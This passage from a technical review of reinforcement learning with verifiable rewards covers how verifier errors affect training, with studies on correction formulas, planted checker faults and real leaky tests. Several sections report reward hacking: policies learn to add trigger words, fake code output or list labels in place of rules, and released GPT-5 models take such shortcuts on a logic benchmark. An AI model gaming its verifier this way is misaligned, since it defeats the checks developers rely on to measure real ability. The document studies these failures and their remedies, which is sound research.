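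Without the penalty, a weak signal in the right direction can get there eventually. With it, training settles where the two pulls balance, and verifier errors weaken only one of them. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that for any positive J below 1, the policy settles at a lower accuracy than it would with perfect rewards. In their idealised model, each update gives

odds of success = starting odds × exp(J/(βσ)),

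where σ is again the standard deviation of the verifier's rewards, now under the previous policy. Take a policy that starts at 20% and a β of 1. With perfect rewards it settles at about 68%, and with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 30% at about 46%. No amount of extra training closes this gap.

The size of the loss depends heavily on β, though. At a β of 0.1, the same formula puts both policies above 99.9%. The proof shows that there is a loss, but a large loss in a real run may come mostly from stopping training after a fixed number of epochs.

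The experiments used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems.

| Policy and benchmark | No errors | FPR 10%, FNR 20% | FPR 30%, FNR 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
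| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

J is 0.7 in the middle column of noise rates and 0.3 in the last, where losses range from 0.2 to 27 points. The largest loss, 30.7 points, occurred when Llama-3.2-1B trained on GSM8K with an FPR of 40% and an FNR of 50%. Neither J nor the model family determines the loss on its own. A Llama model was the most robust on MATH here, but a Llama model collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiment.

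Part of the drop in accuracy may come from the training setup. Gupta and Joshi note that these runs left out clipping, a limit on how much one update can change the probability of an output. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the accuracy of the model trained on noisy rewards by about 6 points. El Mansouri and colleagues agree that clipping stabilises training but argue that it doesn't remove the bias that the errors introduce.

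### Correcting the rewards for known error rates

If a team knows its verifier's error rates, it can try to undo their effect. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways of doing so. The backward correction solves the equation for the expected reward:

corrected reward = (reward − FPR)/J.

This is the formula for correcting a benchmark score, applied to a single verdict. With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 30%, a reward of 1 becomes 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and a reward of 0 becomes −0.1/0.6 = −0.17. The averages then come out right:

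- A correct rollout receives 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1.
- A wrong rollout receives 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.

The correction leaves individual rewards wrong and magnifies their errors. At a J of 0.1, a single flipped verdict changes the corrected reward by 10 points.

GRPO's normalisation would cancel the correction. The formula only shifts all the rewards and scales them by 1/J. Subtracting the group mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scaling. If the verifier accepts two of eight rollouts, the advantage of those two is +1.73 whether the rewards for accepted and rejected rollouts are 1 and 0 or 1.5 and −0.17. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the normalisation and use the corrected values directly as weights in the update.

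El Mansouri and colleagues still subtract the mean. With GRPO, they then divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have, but with Dr. GRPO they skip the division. If all prompts share one pair of error rates, the correction in the Dr. GRPO version just multiplies the reward part of every update by 1/J. A larger learning rate and a proportionally weaker KL penalty would produce the same update, so some of the benefit may be available without measuring error rates.

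The forward correction needs only the FNR. It gives an accepted rollout a weight of FNR and a rejected one a weight of FNR − 1. With an FNR of 30%, these weights are +0.3 and −0.7. A correct rollout then has an average weight of 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. With an FPR of 10%, a wrong rollout has an average weight of 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6, which is −J. On average, only wrong rollouts contribute to the update, which makes them less likely. Since probabilities must add up to 1, this moves the policy in the same direction as rewarding correct rollouts would. The FPR affects only the size of the step.

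This suits rule-based mathematics checkers, which make few false positives. Cai and colleagues estimate the FNR during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV, the small second verifier. They assume that every answer the rule-based checker accepts is correct. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | Rule-based checker | Checker plus TinyV | With forward correction |
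|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based checker alone. Letting TinyV overturn rejections without the correction lowered accuracy for three of the four policies, whereas Xu and colleagues had found gains from a similar setup. New false positives from TinyV could explain the drop, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect.

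El Mansouri and colleagues tested the backward correction with real verifiers, using reward models (language models that score an answer) as judges. One judge, AceMath-7B-RM, had an FPR of 2.0% and an FNR of 39.2%. With Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 points in both tests of Qwen3-0.6B, and by 4.5 and 6.7 points for Llama-3.2-1B. On programming problems, where the judge accepted 53% of wrong solutions, the correction added 1.5 and 0.1 points.

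The researchers measured the judge's false positive rate (FPR) with perturbation tests, in which they changed numbers in correct solutions or added bugs to correct code. The judge's FPR may therefore be different on a policy's own mistakes.

One set of results suggests that the smaller gains are within the variation between runs. El Mansouri and colleagues also tested the backward correction under ordinary GRPO, with normal group normalisation. With one judge, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. They interpret this as harm from an incomplete correction, but by their own algebra the correction should have left every update unchanged in this setup. If the 3.7-point difference is due to chance, only the largest gain clearly exceeds it.

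### Errors that cluster within a group

Both corrections assume that the verifier has the same error rates on every prompt and every kind of answer. To test them when this assumption fails, Cai and colleagues set the FNR to 5% for answers in common formats and 45% for answers in unusual ones, with an FPR of 20% throughout. Uncorrected training reduced Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, although J was positive for both types of format. Training with the backward correction raised accuracy to 31.2%, and the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. The corrections can therefore work with a single average FNR even when the true rate varies with the format.

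Errors that depend on the prompt are harder to correct. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Xin that measured how a rule-based checker's failures cluster across eight rollouts for the same prompt. The intraclass correlation was 0.53, where 0 means failures on different rollouts are unrelated and 1 means the checker fails on all of them or none. At 0.53, eight verdicts give about as much information about the checker's failures as 1.7 independent ones.

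When errors cluster, the checker is more likely to reject every correct rollout for a prompt, as Prime Verifier often did. With two correct rollouts and an FNR of 10%, the chance rises from 1% if errors are independent to 5.8% if the correlation of 0.53 applies to those rejections. A correction can't recover the lost signal, because it gives correct and wrong rollouts the same weight when all eight are rejected.

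However, the correlation doesn't prove that the checker's errors depend on the prompt. The checker can make a false negative only on a correct attempt, so it has eight chances to make one on a prompt that the policy always solves and none on a prompt that the policy never solves. False negatives would therefore cluster somewhat by prompt even if the checker rejected every correct answer with the same probability. Gupta and Joshi accept that differences in difficulty may account for part of the 0.53 correlation.

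### Wrong answers taken from the model's own mistakes

Wrong answer keys violate the assumption more severely. In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones that the model had produced. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were replaced and by 9.8 points when all were.

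The trained policies also did worse than the original model on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for every k above 1. Training apparently removed some correct approaches that the original model would have found with more attempts.

The source of wrong answer keys matters because it affects whether the policy's own mistakes match them. If the policy never matches a wrong key, GRPO learns nothing from that prompt. But if the key is one of the policy's common mistakes, J is negative on that prompt, even if it is high on average, and the mistake earns the reward again in every epoch.

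Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. The correction uses only the average error rate, so it cannot identify the prompts where the reward is reversed. Suppose 10% of keys are wrong and the checker makes no other false negatives, so the FNR is about 10%. On a prompt with a wrong key, the policy's mistake gets a weight of +0.1 and a correct answer gets −0.9. The difference is still 1 in favor of the mistake, the same as before the correction.

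The only remedy that worked was to check the reference answers again. The experiment itself had needed this check, because 16.4% of the answers chosen as wrong turned out to be correct. Either the original key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. Anyone who skips this step trains on supposedly wrong answers that include some correct ones, which makes the policy look more tolerant of noise than it is.

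### Gains from purely random rewards

A purely random reward has a J of 0, so the policy should learn nothing from it. Shao, Li and colleagues reported the opposite in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi point out that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems. They describe three competing explanations:

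- **Clipping.** Random rewards push an answer up as often as down, so the pushes should cancel on average. Clipping can upset this balance in favour of what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing code, which helps it on these problems.
- **Contamination.** Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training may therefore have helped it recall answers it had already seen. On a benchmark without this problem, only correct rewards produced stable gains.
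- **Model strength.** A third group argues that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a learning signal, and reports gains from random rewards in strong models outside the Qwen family too.

The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so none of these explanations has been ruled out. Contamination most directly explains why the gains disappear on newer problems, but it doesn't explain gains in models that haven't seen the benchmark.

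The dispute affects most of the evidence on noisy rewards, because 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen model. If random rewards supply 21.4 of the 29.1 points, only 7.7 points depend on the verifier being right. The policy would keep 74% of its improvement even if the verifier could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. An experiment on this model and benchmark would therefore greatly understate the harm from verifier errors.

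A run with a J of 0 is a good check for this problem. In Rad and colleagues' run, Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points on Python problems. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B failed to learn with rewards flipped on half the questions, so random rewards alone can't explain the 72.02% it scored with 40% flipped. But it started at only 4.82%, so much of the rise may have come from learning to present answers it could already work out.

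This objection applies more strongly to Cai and colleagues' results, since two of their four policies are Qwen2.5-Math models and their benchmarks include MATH-500. It applies less to their Llama model, where the forward correction gained 1.4 points over the rule-based checker, with a reported spread of 0.8 to 0.9 points around each average.

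## Training on errors planted in an arithmetic checker

Random flips in a checker's verdicts give a policy no pattern to exploit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors that follow a pattern. One of their policies reached 86% accuracy when trained with an exact checker, but ended at 0.6% when trained with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python".

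The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The sums came from Reasoning Gym, a library that generates problems with their exact answers, so the researchers could compare every verdict of a faulty checker with the correct one. They trained the policy only on the faulty checker's verdicts and used the correct ones to calculate the true reward, the FPR and the FNR at every step.

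The researchers trained two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each run lasted 500 steps, and each step used 64 sums that had not appeared before, with four rollouts per sum. The researchers set the difficulty so that both models started at a true reward of about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 with an exact checker, a gap wide enough to show when a run went wrong.

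### Final scores by type of error

The table gives accuracy on 500 new sums after training, with 16 attempts at each. The last column uses the researchers' categories. In a delay, the true reward rises late but ends near the level of the error-free run. In a plateau, it stalls well below that level, and in a collapse, it falls during training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
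| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Random, FPR 20% | 84.0% | 89.7% | Delay |
| Random, FPR 50% | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Random, FNR 20% | 85.3% | 89.2% | Delay |
| Random, FNR 50% | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects answers with a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Rejects answers without a displayed formula | 85.1% | 84.6% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
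| Accepts answers within 100% | 66.9% | 50.8% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

"Delay" understates some of these results. With a random FNR of 50%, OLMo ended 13.5 points below its error-free run, which Gupta and Joshi classify as a lower endpoint. A longer run might have closed the gap, but nobody has tried one.

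The same rows also count against a general rule that false positives do more harm than false negatives at equal J. At a J of 0.5, OLMo lost more to false negatives, scoring 80.0% with them and 87.4% with false positives. Qwen lost slightly more to false positives, but the 2-point difference could easily be chance.

The format errors depend on whether an answer contains the LaTeX command that opens a displayed formula, which the policies often used when they trained with an exact checker. If the checker rejects every answer with this command, the policy stops using it and then learns from valid rewards. A checker that makes only false negatives never rewards a wrong answer, but it can still harm training. When the checker rejected answers without the command, OLMo ended about 9 points below its error-free run.

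Accepting near-misses did much more damage. The correct answer to the sum above is 79.637. A tolerance of 10% accepts anything from about 71.7 to 87.6, and a tolerance of 100% accepts anything between 0 and about 159. By about step 50 the FPR was close to 1, meaning nearly all of the policy's wrong answers fell inside the tolerance. Almost every rollout then received the same reward of 1, so the policy had little left to learn from. It still ended far above its starting accuracy, probably because getting close to the answer requires most of the arithmetic. Tightening the tolerance from 100% to 10% raised accuracy by only 2.3 points for Qwen and 3.5 for OLMo.

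A plateau and a collapse also differ in how often the policy can still find the right answer in several attempts. Before training, Qwen got at least one of 16 attempts right on 86.2% of the sums. After training with the "Certainly" checker, this figure was 90.0%, close to the 91.0% of the error-free run, so the policy could still reach the answers, though less reliably than it should have. After training with the "python" checker, the figure was 4.0%.

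### What each word drew in

The "Certainly" and "python" checkers have the same fault, and a policy could exploit either one by solving the sum as usual and adding the word somewhere. The policies did this only with "Certainly", opening with "Certainly! Let's solve the arithmetic problem step by step" and then mostly calculating correctly.

When the word "python" was rewarded, the policies switched to writing a short Python program for the sum, followed by a block that was supposed to show its output. Nothing ran the program, so the policy made up the number in the block. In the published example, it answered −33.054 instead of 79.637. The reward reinforced the whole habit of writing code, which produces wrong answers when a model has no interpreter.

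Rad and colleagues' analysis of J doesn't predict this collapse. Neither checker ever rejects a correct answer, so J equals 1 − FPR and can't fall below 0. A correct answer always earns at least as much as a wrong one. But an update that makes one rollout more likely also makes similar rollouts more likely, including wrong ones written in the same style, and J doesn't measure this similarity.

### Conditional advantage

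Egashira and colleagues propose using a trigger's conditional advantage to measure whether it belongs to a good or a bad way of answering. The conditional advantage is the average true advantage (the advantage an exact checker would give) of the rollouts that contain the trigger. It is positive if these rollouts tend to be better than the others in their group, and negative if they tend to be worse.

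In this example, a group again has eight rollouts, two of them correct. The true advantages are +1.73 for the correct rollouts and −0.58 for the wrong ones. "Certainly" appears in both correct rollouts and one wrong one, and "python" appears in three wrong ones.

| | "Certainly" | "python" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rollouts with the word | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong rollouts with the word | 1 | 3 |
| Conditional advantage | (1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58)/3 = +0.96 | −0.58 |
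| Rollouts that the faulty checker accepts | 3, of which 2 are correct | 5, of which 2 are correct |
| Accuracy if every rollout resembled those with the word | 67% | 0% |

Training with either checker makes the word it rewards more common. If the policy starts to answer every sum the way it now does when it writes "Certainly", its accuracy rises from 25% to 67%. Every rollout then contains the word and receives a reward of 1, so learning stops and accuracy plateaus. With "python", the same process ends at 0% accuracy.

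The word's initial frequency matters because a checker's fault has no effect until the policy triggers it. If none of the eight rollouts contained "python", the faulty checker would return the same verdicts as an exact checker. Training would then reinforce the two correct rollouts, neither of which contains code, and "python" would become rarer. A rare word with a positive conditional advantage instead becomes more common, because training reinforces the correct answers it tends to appear in. Once the word is common, the true reward stalls.

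To test this, the researchers trained OLMo with many different three-word phrases as triggers, one run per phrase. They estimated each phrase's frequency and conditional advantage from 10,240 answers by the untrained model, and kept phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They trained on all 30 suitable phrases with a positive conditional advantage and on a random quarter of the 119 with a negative one. Four of the runs show the pattern:

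| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 | To use the phrase at each addition |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 | To use the phrase in correct working |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 | To answer correctly without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 | To repeat the prompt without answering |

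The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but the run with one ended near the error-free level, while the run with the other collapsed. The phrase that caused the collapse was about twice as common at the start. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, so the easiest way to produce it is to copy the prompt.

These runs support the explanation, but they don't provide a practical test for a new verifier, because computing a conditional advantage requires an exact checker and a trigger that is already known. The researchers also don't say how frequent a phrase must be to become dangerous, and even the phrases they selected as "rare" appeared in at least one answer in twenty.

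Conditional advantage also doesn't account for the hardest prompts. If every rollout in a group is wrong, each has a true advantage of zero, so the group adds nothing to the average for or against a trigger. But false positives have the most influence in such groups, so a trigger that looks rare and harmful could still spread there. This may be how template code spread in Meta's search scenarios.

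Conditional advantage also doesn't reflect how reliably a trigger works. In further runs, the checker accepted answers with "python" only some of the time. When it accepted them 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen's true reward fell at first, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, the policies didn't exploit the word at all. Gupta and Joshi attribute the lack of exploitation to a conditional advantage that is too low, but conditional advantage depends only on the exact checker's verdicts, so it is the same at 50% as at 100%.

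The rewards explain part of the result. Writing code earns about 0.8 when the trigger works 80% of the time, while a policy that has learned the arithmetic earns about 0.9. When the trigger always works, writing code earns 1, which is more than doing the arithmetic ever earns. This doesn't explain why the policies ignored the word when it worked 50% of the time, since arithmetic earned only about 0.2 at the start.

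### Fewer errors, worse outcomes

The near-miss checker accepts answers slightly above or below the correct one. Egashira and colleagues halved its tolerance by accepting near-misses on only one side. The one-sided checker accepts fewer wrong answers and rejects no correct ones, so its initial FPR is lower and its J is higher. But it did more harm, especially to OLMo, and could cause a collapse where training with the two-sided checker had reached a plateau.

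The researchers suggest that a one-sided tolerance teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate, depending on the side. If the correct answer is 79.637 and the checker allows answers up to 10% higher, it accepts anything from 79.637 to about 87.6. A policy that aims for the exact answer loses its reward if it comes out slightly low. A policy that aims for about 83.6, the middle of the accepted range, keeps its reward after a small error in either direction. With a symmetric tolerance, the correct answer is the safest target.

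A checker that rejected every answer written in English had the opposite effect. Its initial FNR was close to 1, so its J was close to 0, and random errors at that rate would have left almost no signal. But these errors were systematic, and the policies learned to avoid them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing in English but inserted repeated words that made the language detector fail. The FNR then dropped quickly, and the true reward rose, though later than with the format errors.

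The policy can escape rejection only if it can change whatever causes it. If a checker rejected every answer to questions on one topic, the policy could not earn a reward on that topic and would learn nothing about it.

Two checkers with equal error rates can affect training differently. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplications with a checker that accepted exactly one wrong answer to each. They varied only how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. The model's final accuracy averaged 97.4% when each problem had a different one and 84.0% when all 64 shared one.

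In their explanation, every problem where the checker accepts a wrong answer pushes the model towards that answer, and every problem where the checker rejects it pushes the model away. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on only one problem, the other 63 push the model away from it. The effect did not appear when each problem had its own copy of the model, so that the problems couldn't influence one another. The size of the damage is uncertain, because the ten runs with a fully shared answer ranged from almost no exploitation to more than half of the rewarded answers being wrong. The learning rate also affected whether exploitation rose or fell during training. Still, the explanation fits the word triggers, since "python" earned a reward on every sum.

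### Alternating with an exact checker

Training for longer doesn't repair a plateau or a collapse, so Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker on some of the steps. Using it on one step in ten made the plateaus caused by near-misses and "Certainly" more like delays. With "python", one step in ten only slightly slowed the collapse, but using the exact checker on every second step prevented it.

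In most cases the policy kept using the trigger, and the faulty checker's FPR still rose to 1. An exact checker scores an answer the same whether or not it contains "Certainly", so training on it doesn't discourage the word. The policy learned to combine the trigger with correct working. The faulty checker then accepted every rollout, so the policy learned only from the steps scored by the exact checker, which made up a tenth or half of the run.

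This makes the remedy hard to apply where it is most needed. Preventing the collapse took exact verdicts on half of all rollouts, or 64,000 over a full run. Such verdicts are trivial to obtain for sums, but a developer who could get that many on a harder task might not need the faulty verifier. The surviving trigger is also a risk if the exact checks stop, because the faulty checker can no longer distinguish the policy's correct answers from its wrong ones.

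Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that detecting wrong answers the verifier accepts requires some outside check. Suppose the verifier returns the same verdicts in two worlds, but every answer it accepts is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The complete training record is then the same in both, so analyzing it cannot reveal which world the developer is in.

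Their remedy checks individual answers instead of whole steps. It audits accepted answers to see whether they are correct, then corrects the update to push the policy away from the wrong answers it found. They tested it on a small language model that had to replace a sequence of digits, with a verifier that checked only the last two. After training with ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of all answers were correct. With the correction, 97.2% of answers were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

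Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers seems to take less work than an exact check on every second step, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable. The digit task had one obvious exploit, copying a hint in the prompt, and the researchers had already trained the model on examples of that exploit. Finding a representative sample of a policy's exploits may be harder when they are varied or new.

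### Other models and less tidy errors

Egashira and colleagues found the same main results with three random seeds and with two other training algorithms. OLMo3-32B, a larger model that they trained for only 250 steps, also showed delays, plateaus and a collapse under the same errors.

The starting model mattered more. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the checker that ruined the other policies did it no harm. But rewarding near-misses made it collapse at every tolerance except 0.01%. The researchers think it could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them did little to make it more accurate. A verifier that is harmless for one model can therefore ruin another, which limits what developers can infer from somebody else's training run.

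Some false positives are also hard to exploit. When the checker accepted any answer whose length fell within a set range, the FPR usually stayed below 0.3 and the error only delayed learning. The policies exploited the error more when the range was wide or near 300, about the length answers reached with an exact checker.

Combining errors gave less predictable results. The researchers combined the error that rejects English with the one that accepts "Certainly", and had the checker reject any answer to which both applied. Qwen switched to Chinese and stopped writing "Certainly", and its progress was only delayed. OLMo collapsed completely, although neither error alone had made it collapse.

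All of these runs used one kind of arithmetic problem, and the researchers designed each error by hand. Most of the errors depended on a feature that a policy could reproduce on any sum. Faults in real verifiers are often tied to a particular task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) describes how a weak test suite accepts the same wrong programs for a task every time they appear.

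## Training on verifiers with real faults

Some naturally occurring verifier faults only inflate the training reward, while others ruin the policy. Zhang trained a small coding model on weak unit tests, which raised its training reward by 8 points but hardly changed its accuracy on new problems. In other experiments, a logic checker and two judges accepted tricks that worked on every prompt, and the policies learned to use them.

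### Weak unit tests

MBPP is the set of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+ adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B with GRPO on the same 250 problems, rewarding one copy for passing the original tests and the other for passing the added tests, without using the originals. All other settings were the same, so any systematic difference between the copies comes from the tests. Zhang ran the comparison with five random seeds, with 400 steps per run, and preregistered the main analysis before seeing the results.

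Zhang counts a program as a false positive if it passes the original tests but fails the extra ones. The published counts imply that the original tests rewarded 58.8% of rollouts and the extra tests 50.4%. About 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded were false positives. Judged by the extra tests, the original tests accepted about 18% of wrong programs and rejected very few correct ones, so their J was about 0.8.

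Zhang then tested both copies on 292 new problems, grading them with the extra tests. The copy trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The whole interval is below the preregistered limit of 1.5 points for a tolerable loss.

That is good evidence against a collapse, but weaker evidence against a delay. Training raised accuracy on the new problems by only about 2 points in either case, so a loss of 0.74 points would be more than a third of the gain. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, random errors with a J of 0.8 would slow learning by about a fifth, which would reduce the gain here by roughly 0.4 points. The experiment can't distinguish a loss of that size from no loss.

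Before training, Zhang had used a sampling audit to find the weak tests. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhang ran them against both sets of tests. A problem's leakiness is the share of accepted programs that fail the extra tests. The audit flagged 77 of the 250 training problems. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded rollouts on the flagged problems were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. The rank correlation between a problem's leakiness and its later share of false positives was 0.80. Repeats with a DeepSeek and a Llama model gave correlations of 0.81 and 0.70.

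The audit uses few resources, but it needs a stronger set of tests to compare against, and a developer who has one could train on it instead. The audit is more useful for deciding which tests to repair first, since the 18 worst problems produced about half of the false positives. Sixteen samples also miss rarer faults, and 74 problems that the audit had classed as clean produced false positives during training.

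The extra tests also have faults. Zhang examined all 2,821 false positives from the Qwen runs and confirmed a real bug in 1,342 of them, or 48%. In most of the others, the extra tests had rejected acceptable code, used inputs that the problem rules out, or hit a time limit. Zhang first estimated that 69% had real bugs, and the estimate fell with each round of checking.

### Why the false positives did not spread

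False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded rollouts in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, although the policy had an incentive to produce more of them. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted rollout, every accepted rollout was a false positive, so GRPO reinforced only wrong programs in those groups.

Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded mistakes the model was already making, and that training didn't add new ones. For 9 of 11 recurring mistakes, the same wrong output appeared at least as often in the untrained model's false positives as in the trained model's. When a group contains both a correct program and a false positive, GRPO also gives them the same advantage, so it doesn't favour the wrong one.

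Two features of the set-up probably matter as well. A wrong program that passes the three tests for one problem will normally fail the tests for another, so the policy can't reuse it. The runs were also short, so rewards for a particular wrong program had little chance to build up. Zhang's counts imply 6,400 rollouts per run, or 800 groups of eight, which means each problem came up only about three times.

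Zhang later ran the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps and again found no growth. The evidence is reasonably strong for the DeepSeek model, but for the Llama model the test would have had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points. Even in 800 steps, each problem comes up only six or seven times, which is fewer than in many training runs.

Zhang also looked for harm on the new problems whose tests leaked. The copy trained on the extra tests was 1.6 points ahead with the Qwen model, which suggests some harm, but 1.4 points behind with the DeepSeek model. Neither result is reliable. A handful of problems account for most of the Qwen difference.

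A judge that reads the code could catch many of these bugs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated a correct program above a false positive about 90% of the time when a much smaller model had written both. When it had written the programs itself, it did so only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that bugs are harder to spot when a stronger model writes the code. It doesn't show that a model has particular trouble spotting its own mistakes, because the two sets of programs differ.

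Zhang discloses that language models wrote and ran the code and drafted the paper, while Zhang made the labelling decisions, so an independent replication would be especially valuable.

### A logic checker that tests only the labels

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a verifier with a fault that a model can exploit on every task. Each task in their benchmark, SLR-Bench, describes several trains and gives the direction of each. For example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car", and write it as a short logic program.

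Many different programs can express the same rule, so the checker runs the model's program on the trains in the task and compares the resulting directions with the labels. It therefore also accepts a program that only lists each train's direction, such as "train 0 goes east", even though that program contains no rule and can't predict the direction of a new train.

The researchers' stricter check renames all the trains and cars but leaves their colours and other properties alone. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. The researchers count a program as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the renamed one. This is a perturbation test applied to the task instead of the reference solution, and it needs no labelling. It catches only shortcuts that depend on names, so a program that described each eastbound train by its full set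 of properties would pass both checks without capturing the intended pattern.

Helff and colleagues trained two copies of OLMo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one on each check, to see whether the fault causes the behaviour. With the label-only check, the training reward and the true reward (the reward under the stricter check) rose together until about step 250. The training reward then kept rising while the true reward stalled, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the stricter check, the gap stayed near zero. They did only one run per check, probably because each took 64 GPUs for two days, but a gap of this size is unlikely to be chance.

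Some released models already use the shortcut. The table gives results for three OpenAI models on the 250 hardest tasks. The last column is the sum of the first two.

| Model | Solved with a rule | Accepted through a shortcut | Score with the label-only check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

The label-only check reverses the ranking completely. GPT-5 nano can solve almost none of these tasks but would come first.

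The models used shortcuts mostly on difficult tasks. GPT-5 mini used none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Helff and colleagues link the behaviour to RLVR because GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never used a shortcut. Their two training runs are better evidence than this comparison of released models, because OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models used no shortcuts despite training with RLVR. The third, OLMo-3.1 32B, had more RLVR training than OLMo-3 32B and used 13 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks.

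### Judges added to a mathematics checker

Cruder tricks can fool judges. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared rule-based mathematics checkers with several language models, first on a fixed set of answers and then as sources of reward in training.

On the fixed set, the rule-based checkers had at least 99% precision. Their recall on answers from a strong reasoning model ranged from 78% to 95%, depending on the checker and the problems. This was lower than their recall on answers from weaker models. On general science questions, recall was only 35% to 58%.

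To recover the lost answers, the researchers added a second verifier to check rejected answers, as in TinyV. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO using this hybrid and tried several language models as the second verifier. The first two score columns show average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint, with one column for each of two training problem sets. The third shows accuracy on difficult science questions after training on general science.

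| Reward | Mathematics (DeepScaleR) | Mathematics (Skywork-OR1) | Science | Exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0% | 41.0% | 36.4% | |
| Rule-based checker alone | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% | No |
| With an untrained 1.5B model | 57.3% | not tested | not tested | No |
| With the same model after fine-tuning | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% | Yes, in all three |
| With general-verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% | No |

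The hybrid with the untrained model gained 2.3 points over the rule-based checker and took 25.7% more training time. Xu and colleagues report a similar gain for TinyV, with less added training time. The hybrid's gain comes from comparing best checkpoints, so part of it could be luck, but general-verifier, a small verifier from another team, gave gains of 2 to 3.6 points on all three datasets.

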